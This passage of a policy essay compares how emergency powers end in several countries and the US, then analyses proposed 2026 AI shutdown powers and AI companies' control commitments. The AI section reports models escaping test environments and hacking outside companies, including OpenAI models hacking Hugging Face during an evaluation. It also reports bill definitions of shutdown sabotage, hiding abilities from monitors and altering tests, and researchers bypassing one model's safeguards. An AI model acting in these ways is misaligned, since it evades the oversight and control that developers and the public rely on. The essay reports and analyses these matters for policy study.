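The effort these governments put into legal justification suggests that it was more than a label. A wish for respectability was probably part of the reason in Taiwan and Egypt, but the need for officials to obey seems a better explanation, because each official can point to a document and expect the others to do the same. That would explain why the generals in Myanmar made the effort. It doesn't explain Syria, where the Baath maintained emergency rule for 48 years with almost no legal effort of this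 kind.

Two papers by Bjørnskov and Voigt give the causal view some statistical support. In *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (2022), they found that governments were more likely to step up repression after terrorist attacks when the constitution gave them more discretion in an emergency. Most of these governments were largely autocratic, and the law's wording should make no difference to them if the law were only a label. In *States of Emergency after Domestic Turmoil* (2024), they also found that civil liberties fell further when an emergency followed a coup.

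Neither finding is decisive. Strong rulers tend to write themselves generous emergency clauses, so a permissive constitution may just be a sign of a ruler who would repress people under any constitution. Likewise, the officers who declare an emergency after a coup may be the ones who already planned to be harsher. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2024) reports results suggesting that constitutions constrain even military coup governments. But the same chapter reports that easier procedures led to more declarations after natural disasters but not during political turmoil, when a threatened ruler has the most reason to declare an emergency.

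The dispute seems easier to resolve if one asks what each ruler would have lost without the emergency. Chiang would have lost his legal claim to a third term in 1960, and his parliament its claim to sit without re-election. Min Aung Hlaing would have lost the formal power to make laws. Mubarak would have had to bring his detainees before ordinary courts, though he could still have sent some to military ones. Brunei's Sultan would have lost some convenience. Emergency rule did the most to delay a handover where it directly kept people in office, and the least where the ordinary constitution already kept them there.

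Ukraine fits neither theory well. Its emergency law causes the delay, because elections are illegal under martial law. But even if parliament repealed the ban, Russian missiles would still threaten voting.

### From emergency power to ordinary law: France

A government can end a state of emergency and keep much of the power it gained, as France did. On 13 November 2015 gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris, and the government declared a state of emergency that night. Kilpatrick (2020) covers the next two years in *When a Temporary State of Emergency becomes Permanent*.

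Officials could now search homes and confine people to a place of residence without a judge's prior approval. A week later parliament extended the emergency by three months and loosened the test for house arrest. Previously a person's activity had to be dangerous to public safety and order, but now the authorities needed only "serious reasons to believe" that the person's behaviour was a threat.

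The ministries counted 3,099 searches, almost two-thirds of them in the first two weeks, and 382 house arrests. The searches turned up many weapons and led to several hundred prosecutions, often over drugs or stolen goods. By January 2016 only two of the resulting cases had reached the counter-terrorism department of the Paris prosecutor's office. Kilpatrick reports that the measures fell heavily on Muslims, and that the authorities also used them to keep environmental activists and trade unionists from protesting.

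Each extension was tied to a particular event. The one in May 2016 covered a football championship and the Tour de France. After an attacker killed 86 people in Nice that July, the National Assembly added six months, although a commission of inquiry had found that the emergency had done little for security. Kilpatrick argues that repeated extensions while the threat remains undiminished show that the measures have failed. That may be true, but nobody can count the attacks that the searches and house arrests prevented, and this uncertainty tends to favour another extension.

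By 2017 the French government, like Egypt's, wanted to end the emergency without giving up the powers. It told the Council of State, which advises on draft laws, that a new statute would "reinforce permanently the tools and means at the disposal of the authorities". Parliament passed the statute in October, and the emergency ended on 1 November. The law let officials close places of worship, set up security zones, restrict suspects' movements and search homes in the name of preventing terrorism. Parliament set these powers to expire at the end of 2020, later extended them, and made them permanent in 2021.

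The permanent version was milder than the emergency one. A judge had to authorise each home search in advance, and people under restriction could leave the house and go to work. The government could fairly say that it had brought exceptional powers back under legal control, and critics could fairly reply that measures that seemed drastic in 2015 had become ordinary peacetime law.

France's state of emergency did not delay a handover. The French elected a new president and a new National Assembly in the spring of 2017, while it was in force, and the governing party lost both elections. The new government then wrote the emergency powers into permanent law. Lührmann and Rooney describe a similar risk in more authoritarian settings, where even opponents who win office have less reason to restore the old rules while they are establishing themselves.

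Moving emergency powers into ordinary law has worse effects in countries where rulers are trying to stay in power. Syria moved seven-day detention into ordinary law on the day its emergency ended, and Egypt did the same with curfew powers in 2021. Turkey went further by replacing its parliamentary system with a powerful presidency during the emergency that followed the failed coup of 2016, while the government was restricting political activity. The emergency ended in 2018, but the presidency kept its new powers.

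*Informal Constitutional Change in Prolonged States of Emergency* (Andreieva, 2024), a thesis on Ukraine, Georgia, Colombia and Peru, argues that a long emergency can alter how a constitution works without any amendment, for instance when soldiers take over police work or institutions are reorganised around the crisis. When such changes happen without legislation, they are harder to reverse because there is no statute to repeal.

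Once emergency powers are in ordinary law, the government can no longer cite the emergency as its reason for delaying an election. This helps people waiting for a handover, but they may face the same detention and the same courts as before, and the powers no longer come up for a renewal vote on a set date.

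## Rules meant to make emergencies end

Constitutions tend to cover who may declare an emergency, and on what grounds, in much more detail than how it ends. Johnson, in *Permanent Emergency*, calls this an "exit problem" and blames bad design more than weak politicians or timid judges. If Johnson is right, better rules should produce shorter emergencies. Governments have tried several rules for ending emergencies, including one that is more than two thousand years old.

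### Rome's six-month dictators

In a crisis, the Senate of the Roman Republic could propose that the consuls, the two chief executives, appoint a dictator with vast military and police powers. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes two rules that kept the office temporary. A consul could not appoint himself, so he gave up power by appointing a dictator and had good reason to resist an unnecessary appointment. The dictator also had to leave office after six months, and nobody could renew his term.

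About ninety men held the Roman dictatorship over some three hundred years, and according to Ackerman none of them broke the six-month rule. The office later fell out of use until Sulla revived it in 82 BC, just after capturing Rome with his own army, and took the title without a time limit. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. The rule worked while aristocrats took turns in office, but it failed once generals commanded troops personally loyal to them.

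Ackerman does not want to copy the Roman model, because modern democracies choose experienced leaders and it would be odd to replace a leader like Churchill just as the war got difficult. But a country can keep its prime minister and still let someone else decide whether the emergency continues. In Myanmar's last two extensions, however, Min Aung Hlaing both requested the extra time and considered the request.

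### The arithmetic of renewal

A sunset clause is supposed to make legislators decide whether to keep a law. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* recommends a limit of four or five years on laws passed in a crisis. Its example is the American war authorisations of 2001 and 2002, which had no expiry date and were still in force two decades later. With an expiry date, Congress might have renewed them, but it would have had to debate them first.

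How much a sunset clause shortens an emergency depends on how often the emergency comes up for renewal and how likely each renewal is to pass. Suppose each period lasts *d* years and each renewal passes with probability *p*, regardless of earlier votes. The first period is certain, the second occurs with probability *p*, the third with probability *p*², and so on. The expected length in years is therefore *d*(1 + *p* + *p*² + …) = *d*/(1 − *p*).

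| Length of each period | *p* = 0.80 | *p* = 0.95 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.2 years | 4.9 years | 25 years |
| Six months | 2.5 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Two years | 10 years | 40 years | 200 years |

If each renewal has a 95 percent chance of passing, shortening the renewal period from two years to six months reduces the emergency's expected length from 40 years to 10. Keeping the two-year period but raising the chance of refusal from 5 percent to 20 percent also cuts it to 10 years.

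The formula assumes that each vote is independent of the others, but real votes rarely are. The same deputies vote each time, under the same party leaders and usually with much the same information. If the result instead depended only on who won the last election, and the ruling party won 95 percent of elections held every five years, the emergency would last about 100 years on average. This would be true whether parliament voted on it twice a year or once every two years.

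Egypt under Mubarak was much closer to this second model. Parliament approved every renewal until an uprising and a freer election changed who sat in it. In Brunei, elections don't affect *p*, because the Sultan alone decides and can set it as he likes.

More frequent votes can still help if something might happen between them, such as a split in the governing party or a scandal over detentions. But neither the 40 years nor the 10 is a reliable prediction for any actual country.

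### Raising the bar each time

Ackerman proposes emergency powers for responding to terrorist attacks that become harder to renew over time. The executive could act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority of the legislature could then approve the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent.

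Ackerman expects the rising threshold to affect behaviour well before a vote fails. A president who will soon need opposition support has a reason to use the powers sparingly. Legislators who dislike the emergency can vote for it once or twice, while the public is frightened, and then oppose it. The government would also find it harder to campaign as the country's saviour if it needed opposition votes to extend the emergency.

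South Africa has a milder version in section 37 of its constitution, reproduced in ICT Policy Africa's *Bill of Rights*. A declaration lasts 21 days. The National Assembly can extend it by up to three months at a time, after a public debate. The first extension needs a majority of all members and every later one needs 60 percent. The threshold never rises above that, so it would not have restrained the African National Congress for most of the democratic era. The party held more than 60 percent of the seats by itself from 1994 until the 2019 election.

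No South African government has declared an emergency under section 37. During the pandemic the government instead used a 2002 disaster law, which let a minister extend the state of disaster month by month without a vote in parliament. The state of disaster lasted from March 2020 to April 2022. The government had a respectable reason to use this law, which, unlike section 37, did not let it suspend constitutional rights. Still, a strict rule on emergencies does little to limit their length if a looser law covers the same crisis.

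If members of parliament vote as their party tells them, a government with 75 percent of the votes passes the first three of Ackerman's thresholds but fails at 80 percent, so its emergency ends after six to seven and a half months. A government with 85 percent passes every threshold and can extend the emergency indefinitely by holding a vote every two months. The table applies the same thresholds to three real votes.

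| Vote | For–against | Share of votes cast | Where it fails | Share of all seats | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, May 2010 | 308–101 | 75% | 80% | 68% | 70% |
| Ukraine, October 2026 | 293–1 | Over 99% | Never | 65% | 70% |
| Israel, December 2024 | 29–7 | 81% | Never | 24% | First vote |

Under the supermajority rule, Mubarak's two-year renewal would have shrunk to between four and eight months. Even if every absent deputy had voted for it, he would have had about 78 percent. (One report gave 103 votes against, which doesn't change the result.) Later in 2010, Egypt held a parliamentary election amid widespread reports of fraud, and Mubarak's party took more than 80 percent of the seats. A government that can rig an election can also secure the supermajority it needs, and requiring one gives it another reason to rig the election.

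Ukraine shows the opposite danger. If the law counted all 450 seats, as South Africa's counts all members, Ackerman's 80 percent test would have ended martial law during the invasion. Almost all of the shortfall came from vacant seats and deputies who did not vote for it. Counting only votes cast would have let Israel's emergency pass with the support of 29 of 120 members. Such a rule would probably need both a quorum and a threshold based on occupied seats.

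### Colombia's caps and the courts

Colombia spent decades under an almost continuous state of siege before it adopted a new constitution in 1991. The president may now declare a "state of internal disturbance" for 90 days and extend it twice by 90 days each time, to a maximum of 270 days. The second extension needs the Senate's approval. A separate state of emergency, for economic, social or environmental crises, can last up to 30 days at a time and no more than 90 days in a calendar year.

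The calendar-year cap closes the loophole that Egypt's government used in 2017, when it let one emergency lapse and declared another within days. A Colombian president could still combine 90 days at the end of one year with 90 at the start of the next, but could not extend the emergency further that year. The 270-day cap is weaker because the constitution does not say how long a president must wait before declaring a new disturbance.

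Colombia's Constitutional Court makes up for much of that weakness. It reviews every emergency decree, even if no one sues, and it has struck down emergency declarations themselves. In 1995 it annulled President Ernesto Samper's state of internal disturbance because the violence he cited was a chronic problem that the government should handle with its ordinary powers. In 2003 it annulled the second extension of an emergency that Álvaro Uribe had declared. Colombia has spent far less time under emergency rule since 1991 than before, despite years of civil war, and the court probably contributed as much to that as the caps did.

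In their 1995 ruling, the Colombian judges took a persistent danger as evidence that the situation was no longer exceptional. Most rulers who prolonged emergencies, including Chiang Kai-shek and the Assads, instead used such a danger to justify keeping their powers.

Few courts go that far. Ackerman describes a cycle in which American judges allow almost anything during a crisis and regret it later. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and Congress did not compensate the detainees until 1988. Ackerman adds that this recovery depends on the crisis ending, and a war on terrorism, unlike the war with Japan, may not end. France's highest administrative court promised the strictest scrutiny of emergency measures after 2015, but Johnson reports that judges applied a lower standard to nearly half of them.

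### The US National Emergencies Act

The United States has the best-documented sunset clause, though perhaps also the least effective. According to Little, writing for History.com, a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. The *National Emergencies Act* of 1976 ended all four and gave future emergencies a one-year limit. An emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the 90 days before, the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends that notice to Congress, according to a presidential message reproduced by congress.wiki (2026).

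The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026, of which 51 appear to have been in force that month. The oldest of those 51 dates from November 1979, when Iranian militants were holding American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents have sent notices renewing the emergency every year since. In September 2026 Donald Trump renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, reports that he justified the renewal by saying that "the terrorist threat continues".

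Renewal takes very little effort. The White House's *Notice of January 12, 2026* (2026) continued emergencies under five separate orders in one document. Nor does it depend on the danger staying the same. EconoTimes' *White House Extends Global Illicit Drug Trafficking Emergency One Year* (2026) reported another extension this December although overdose deaths had fallen by 14 percent and fentanyl deaths by 22 percent. (The president could reply that drugs still kill a great many Americans, which is true.)

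The annual limit ends emergencies that presidents forget to renew or no longer want. Nobody seems to have renewed the swine flu emergency of 2009 or a 2020 emergency about the electricity grid. But a president can declare a new emergency, as Trump did for the grid in August 2026 with the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026).

Under the original Act, a simple majority of both houses could end an emergency without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not use this kind of legislative veto. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) explains that Congress must now pass a resolution that the president can veto, and needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the attempt to override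 him fell short of two-thirds. The only emergency on the Brennan Center's list that Congress itself ended is the one for COVID-19, in April 2023.

The Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether each emergency should continue. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) describes fast-track procedures for these votes, but The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* reports that Congress has "basically never" held the reviews. The law provides no penalty for skipping them, and the emergency continues without them. Taiwan's emergency also continued after its Assembly missed its 1950 review.

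American courts rarely ask whether an emergency exists. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump imposed under emergency powers, because the statute did not authorise them. The ruling left the emergency in place, and a month later he renewed it for another year. At an earlier hearing in the case, the government argued that courts could not examine the threat behind the tariffs. According to The Preamble, one judge asked, "If they're not reviewable, how are they limits?" Diamond wants judges to examine the facts more closely when an administration has a record of doubtful emergencies.

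Reformers want emergencies to end unless Congress votes to continue them. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, complains that presidents treat these powers as blank checks. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Article One Act* (2026), a bill from June, a renewal would fail unless Congress approved it. An earlier version, which set a 30-day limit on new declarations, passed a House committee unanimously in 2024 but never reached a floor vote. Opponents now need two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency, but under the bill they would need only a majority in one. If the president's party controlled both houses, though, renewal could become as routine as it was in Cairo.

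None of these emergencies has postponed an American election. Most of them authorise sanctions against foreigners, so they are only partly comparable to those in Egypt or Myanmar. They are still good evidence about sunset clauses, because they show what happens when the person who uses a power also decides whether to renew it.

### Do legal limits matter at all?

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive in an emergency because it has better information and can act faster. They thought judges who second-guess it are at least as likely to block a useful measure as a harmful one. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argued that laws such as the National Emergencies Act barely restrain presidents, and that politics restrains them instead, through elections, public opinion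 and the need to seem trustworthy.

Much of the evidence supports skeptics of legal limits on emergency rule. Politics rather than law removed Indira Gandhi, and Syria's officers ignored the emergency law they inherited. The Ukrainian figures also partly support the skeptics' worry that such limits can block useful measures, since a badly drafted threshold could have ended martial law while Russian troops were still in the country.

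Posner and Vermeule's argument is harder to apply to countries where governments can use emergency powers to suppress political opposition. They write about the United States, where opponents of the president can organise, publish and win elections. Mubarak's police arrested people for putting up posters against the renewal of emergency rule. If public opinion is the real check on a government, a rule that stops the government from jailing its critics indefinitely helps preserve that check.

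Rules can also affect what political pressure can achieve. In May 2012 Egypt's generals needed parliament's approval to extend the emergency and did not have it. If the emergency had lasted until repealed, as in Syria, the same parliament would have had to pass a repeal and get the generals to accept it. A limit on duration need not slow the first response. Ackerman's plan lets the government act at once and requires broad agreement only months later, after there has been time to gather evidence and debate.

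Ackerman concedes a different objection, that an elaborate emergency procedure may tempt officials to use it for moderate crises. Tribe and Gudridge also opposed separate constitutional rules for emergencies in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004). The American experience gives some support to the objection about overuse, because the 1976 Act was meant to end four emergencies and the country now has more than fifty.

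### Which rule would have changed which case

Taiwan is the clearest case where a small change of wording might have mattered. If the Provisions had lapsed automatically when nobody held the 1950 review, the National Assembly would have had too few delegates to restore them in 1954, and Chiang would have needed another legal route to a third term in 1960. He might well have found one, given how helpful the court was to him that year.

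In Egypt, rising vote thresholds could have cut Mubarak's later renewals to a few months each, at least until the election of late 2010. They would not have constrained Sisi, whose parliament voted unanimously. A calendar-year cap like Colombia's would have made his cycle of new declarations clearly illegal, but someone would still have had to enforce it.

Deleting the word "normally" from Myanmar's cap on extensions of emergency rule would have removed the army's legal argument for exceeding it. But the army's own tribunal would probably have accepted another argument, and the same tribunal would have ruled on any Roman-style ban on extending one's own powers.

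A rule of this kind would not have helped in Syria, because no court or parliament could object when the officers broke the existing rule. For one to work in Brunei, the Sultan would first have to create an institution that could refuse to renew the emergency.

Ukraine has no obvious need for any of these rules yet. If a ceasefire holds and martial law continues, the most useful rule would be one like Israel's, which requires a separate vote to postpone an election. Deputies could then keep martial law for the army's sake without extending their own terms.

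Supermajority rules work only if the opposition holds enough seats to deny the government a supermajority, and caps and judicial review work only if the government obeys judges. An automatic lapse requires less, since nobody has to win a vote or a lawsuit to end the emergency. But police and soldiers still have to stop using the emergency powers when the date passes, and in 2012 Egypt's military regained some of them within two weeks of the lapse.

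## AI emergency powers and promises to share control, as written

In the second half of 2026, American politicians proposed several emergency powers over artificial intelligence after AI models had escaped from test environments and broken into outside companies' systems. None of the proposals is law, and none would postpone an election. They would let officials order a company to stop or restrict a model, a far narrower power than Mubarak or Min Aung Hlaing held. The proposals differ on what triggers the power, who judges the danger, how long an order lasts and who can end it, the same points that mattered in Egypt and Myanmar.

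### A shutdown order with no end date

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to cut off a model's users or shut the model down. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, as co-sponsor. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, but only if the company offers such technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

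The Secretary could act once a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include a model sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. The bill also counts any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This category is very wide, and arguably covers a coding model that quietly alters a test so that its own program passes. But the order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so the Secretary could hardly justify shutting down a major model over an altered test.

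The trigger is strict in one way, because the incident must already have happened. Brunei's Sultan, by contrast, can proclaim an emergency over a threatened danger. The incident must also have happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws.

That exception could lead to disputes. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill appeared days after news that OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal evaluation of their hacking abilities. Had the bill been in force, OpenAI could have argued that this was structured testing, and the government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the models had left.

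The Secretary would decide through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence would have to be consulted, but neither could veto an order.

The bill sets no time limit on an order, requires no renewal and names no condition that would end it. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Congress would receive a report but would not vote.

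If a company fixed the fault in the fourth month, the bill would give it no procedure for asking to switch the model back on. It would have to rely on the Secretary's goodwill or seek relief under general administrative law. It could argue that the order was no longer proportionate because the danger no longer justified it, much as the UN Human Rights Committee interprets strict necessity to include a time limit. But by then the 60 days for a petition under the bill would have passed.

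The sponsors can reasonably answer that a model that resisted being shut down does not become safe just because 90 days have passed, and that an automatic expiry could put it back in service before anyone understood what had gone wrong. The bill also requires the company to preserve the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so a shutdown would be reversible. Unlike Mubarak's detainees, a company with half a billion dollars in revenue can hire lawyers and lobby Congress. Still, the bill could require the Secretary to review each order every few months without making any expire.

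### Ninety days at a time

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that California Republican Jay Obernolte put forward the same week, has much more detailed rules on duration. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with less computing power could fall outside the Act.

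To issue an order, the Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to be helping someone make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The harm has to be much greater than under the Kill Switch Act, but the Secretary need not wait for it to happen. The definition excludes risks from lawful federal activity, so the government's own lawful use of a model could not trigger an order.

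The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. To continue beyond that, the Secretary would have to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed, with a written finding that set out the facts. A final order would last 90 days.

A suspension could therefore last no more than 135 days without a renewal. Each renewal could extend it by at most 90 days and would need a new finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal". The bill does not limit the number of renewals, and 19 would be enough to keep a model suspended for five years.

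The Secretary could not let a provisional order lapse and then issue another on the same facts. Egypt's government did roughly that with its state of emergency in October 2017. Because every final order must follow a provisional one, a suspension that lapsed through neglect would be hard to revive. A restriction under this bill therefore ends if no one acts, while one under the Kill Switch Act continues.

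Each order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, stresses that the Secretary must rescind an order once those conditions are met or the risk has passed. Companies could apply to have an order rescinded at any time and would get an answer within 14 days. A second application could be rejected without a full review unless it presented new facts.

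This termination condition is better than any the six governments set for themselves, because the Secretary has to write it down at the start, when it is harder to tailor it to justify a delay. But the Secretary would also judge whether the company had met it.

Outside checks would come late. A company could request a hearing within ten days, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order, but the Secretary could appoint the hearing officer. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could hear only constitutional claims against it. A federal court in Washington could overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, a standard that leaves officials a good deal of discretion. Congress would get a copy of every order and renewal within three days but, as under the Kill Switch Act, would have no vote.

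Even so, a renewal would take more work than one under the National Emergencies Act, where a president can continue five emergencies with one short notice. The Secretary would have to explain in writing why the danger was still imminent, publish the renewal with any necessary redactions, and defend it if the company sued.

The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause is meant to rule out looser alternatives, such as the disaster law that South Africa's government used during the pandemic. A president could still give a different reason for acting, such as espionage or trade, unless a court found that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

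AI companies might welcome a single route like this. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes an Anthropic proposal with similar thresholds (50 deaths or $1 billion in damage) that would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. One decision-maker is easier for a company to deal with than several, and also easier to influence.

The terms above are from the July version. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for corporate risk managers, describes a later version that adds an Office of AI Security and civil penalties for near misses.

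### Two proposals from November

California's proposal came on 18 November, from a review that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered in September. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), it would require AI companies to prepare tested ways to shut down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model designing its own successor without human input.

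The summary does not define an emergency, name the official who would declare one or set a time limit. The full report evidently goes further, since Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI credits it with detailed guidance on emergency shutdowns, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Bullock also calls the limit on self-improvement a ban, whereas the governor's office refers to authority to impose a cap. The difference affects how long the limit might last, because ending a ban written into law would require a new law, while the officials who set a cap could presumably raise or remove it themselves.

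Newsom leaves office in January, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI developers, wanted Newsom to act sooner, by calling a special session or using powers he already had. A statute would take longer, but it would let the legislature decide who can end a shutdown as well as who can start one.

The next day, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act). In the announcement, Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement also promises due process, but it does not specify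 who would judge the danger or how long an order would last. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so they may not have settled these points.

Bureau of AI objects that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are standards that call for judgment rather than measurement, and that the evidence needed to meet them is unclear. This is a fair complaint about the summaries, but a purely numerical trigger has drawbacks too, since an official who had to wait for a tenth death would act too late. The FRONTIER Act combines a broad standard with a written finding of fact, which seems a better way to limit discretion than a number alone.

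A company could be subject to both federal and state shutdown orders. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" that would leave states free to go further. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it does not include shutdown orders in that list. If Congress passed that version and California passed a shutdown law, the federal government could lift its order while California kept its own in force.

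### Senator Sanders's declaration

On 2 December Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, notes that only the president can formally declare one under the National Emergencies Act. The speech changed no law, so it began no formal emergency that could expire or that anyone would need to end.

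Sanders wanted Congress to pass a bill rather than give the president emergency powers. He wrote the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar. It would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI with intellectual abilities beyond those of humans. The bill has been in a Senate committee since September. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January.

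Sanders based his argument on precaution. In remarks quoted in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), he allowed that experts' fears might be misplaced but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry." Precaution would be a poor ground for suspending human rights under the Siracusa Principles, which reject the mere apprehension of danger. It is a much more ordinary ground for regulating products, and governments often restrict drugs and aircraft on suspicion.

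A president who declared a national emergency over AI could keep renewing it, as presidents have done with those over Iran and the September 11 attacks.

### The export controls of June 2026

The US Commerce Department had already taken a drastic step against AI models in June 2026, when it placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them.

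The controls covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Later that month the department lifted the controls and Anthropic restored both models.

Roll Call reported why the department imposed the controls but not why it lifted them. Anthropic may have fixed the weakness, since the trigger was one known method of getting round one model's safeguards. Or the department may have decided that the controls were too disruptive once a rule aimed at foreigners had also cut off Americans. Both explanations are guesses, but either would make this emergency easier to end than one declared over terrorism or Communism, because somebody could check whether the problem was gone and many paying customers wanted the models back.

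The department ended the controls within the month by its own choice. The episode shows that an emergency measure on AI can be short, but not that anyone else could have ended it if the department had refused.

### What the companies have promised

An AI steward is a company, government or international body that controls advanced AI and says it does so on behalf of others. OpenAI and Anthropic both fit this definition, and both have made commitments about who should benefit from their systems or oversee them. However, a promise to share benefits does not commit a company to giving up control.

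OpenAI's *Charter* (2018) contains something close to a conditional handover. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. As a typical trigger, the charter suggests a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

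OpenAI would have to judge its rival's values and chances of success, and it could find fault with either if it wanted to keep competing. Even if it kept the promise, control would pass to another developer, not to the public. The charter also commits OpenAI to use its influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power", but it sets no date or test for this commitment.

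In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has formal authority over the company because it appoints the directors. It also holds a large stake in the company to spend on charitable work. The arrangement sets out who is in charge now but gives no date for passing control to anyone else.

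Anthropic set a deadline for a transfer of control, though only within the company. When it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said that five trustees with no financial stake in the company would choose some of its directors. Their share would grow as the company reached set dates and fundraising totals, and would become a majority within four years. Outsiders can check whether the company keeps this promise by counting the board seats that the trustees fill.

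The trustees choose their own successors, so the public has no vote. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the majority required rises as the trustees gain power. This is a reasonable safeguard against a badly designed trust, but it also leaves the people giving up control with a way to take it back.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's most recent commitments in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published on 30 November 2026. He said the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend). As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

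The same essay announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. Anyone can check in January whether training has begun, although "at least" leaves room for a longer wait. Nobody outside Anthropic can say when the filters will have improved enough, because the company has published no threshold and will judge the matter itself. Amodei may have good reasons for not setting a release date, since Anthropic can decide how long to wait before training but cannot know in advance how long a technical problem will take to solve.

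During such a pause the company still has the models, and some of the people who build them have wondered whether that arrangement should become permanent. Axios reported on 24 November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, though this was not company policy. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

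The two House bills would treat internal models differently. The FRONTIER Act covers a developer's "internal use" of a model as well as its sale, so the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a system that no customer had ever used. The Kill Switch Act covers only companies that make such technology available to third parties. It would not cover a developer that kept all its models to itself unless officials changed the definition, which the bill requires them to update every year. The wording is less clear about a company that sells one model and keeps a stronger one in-house.

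### Bans with exit conditions

Other proposals would stop some AI development until a condition is met. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

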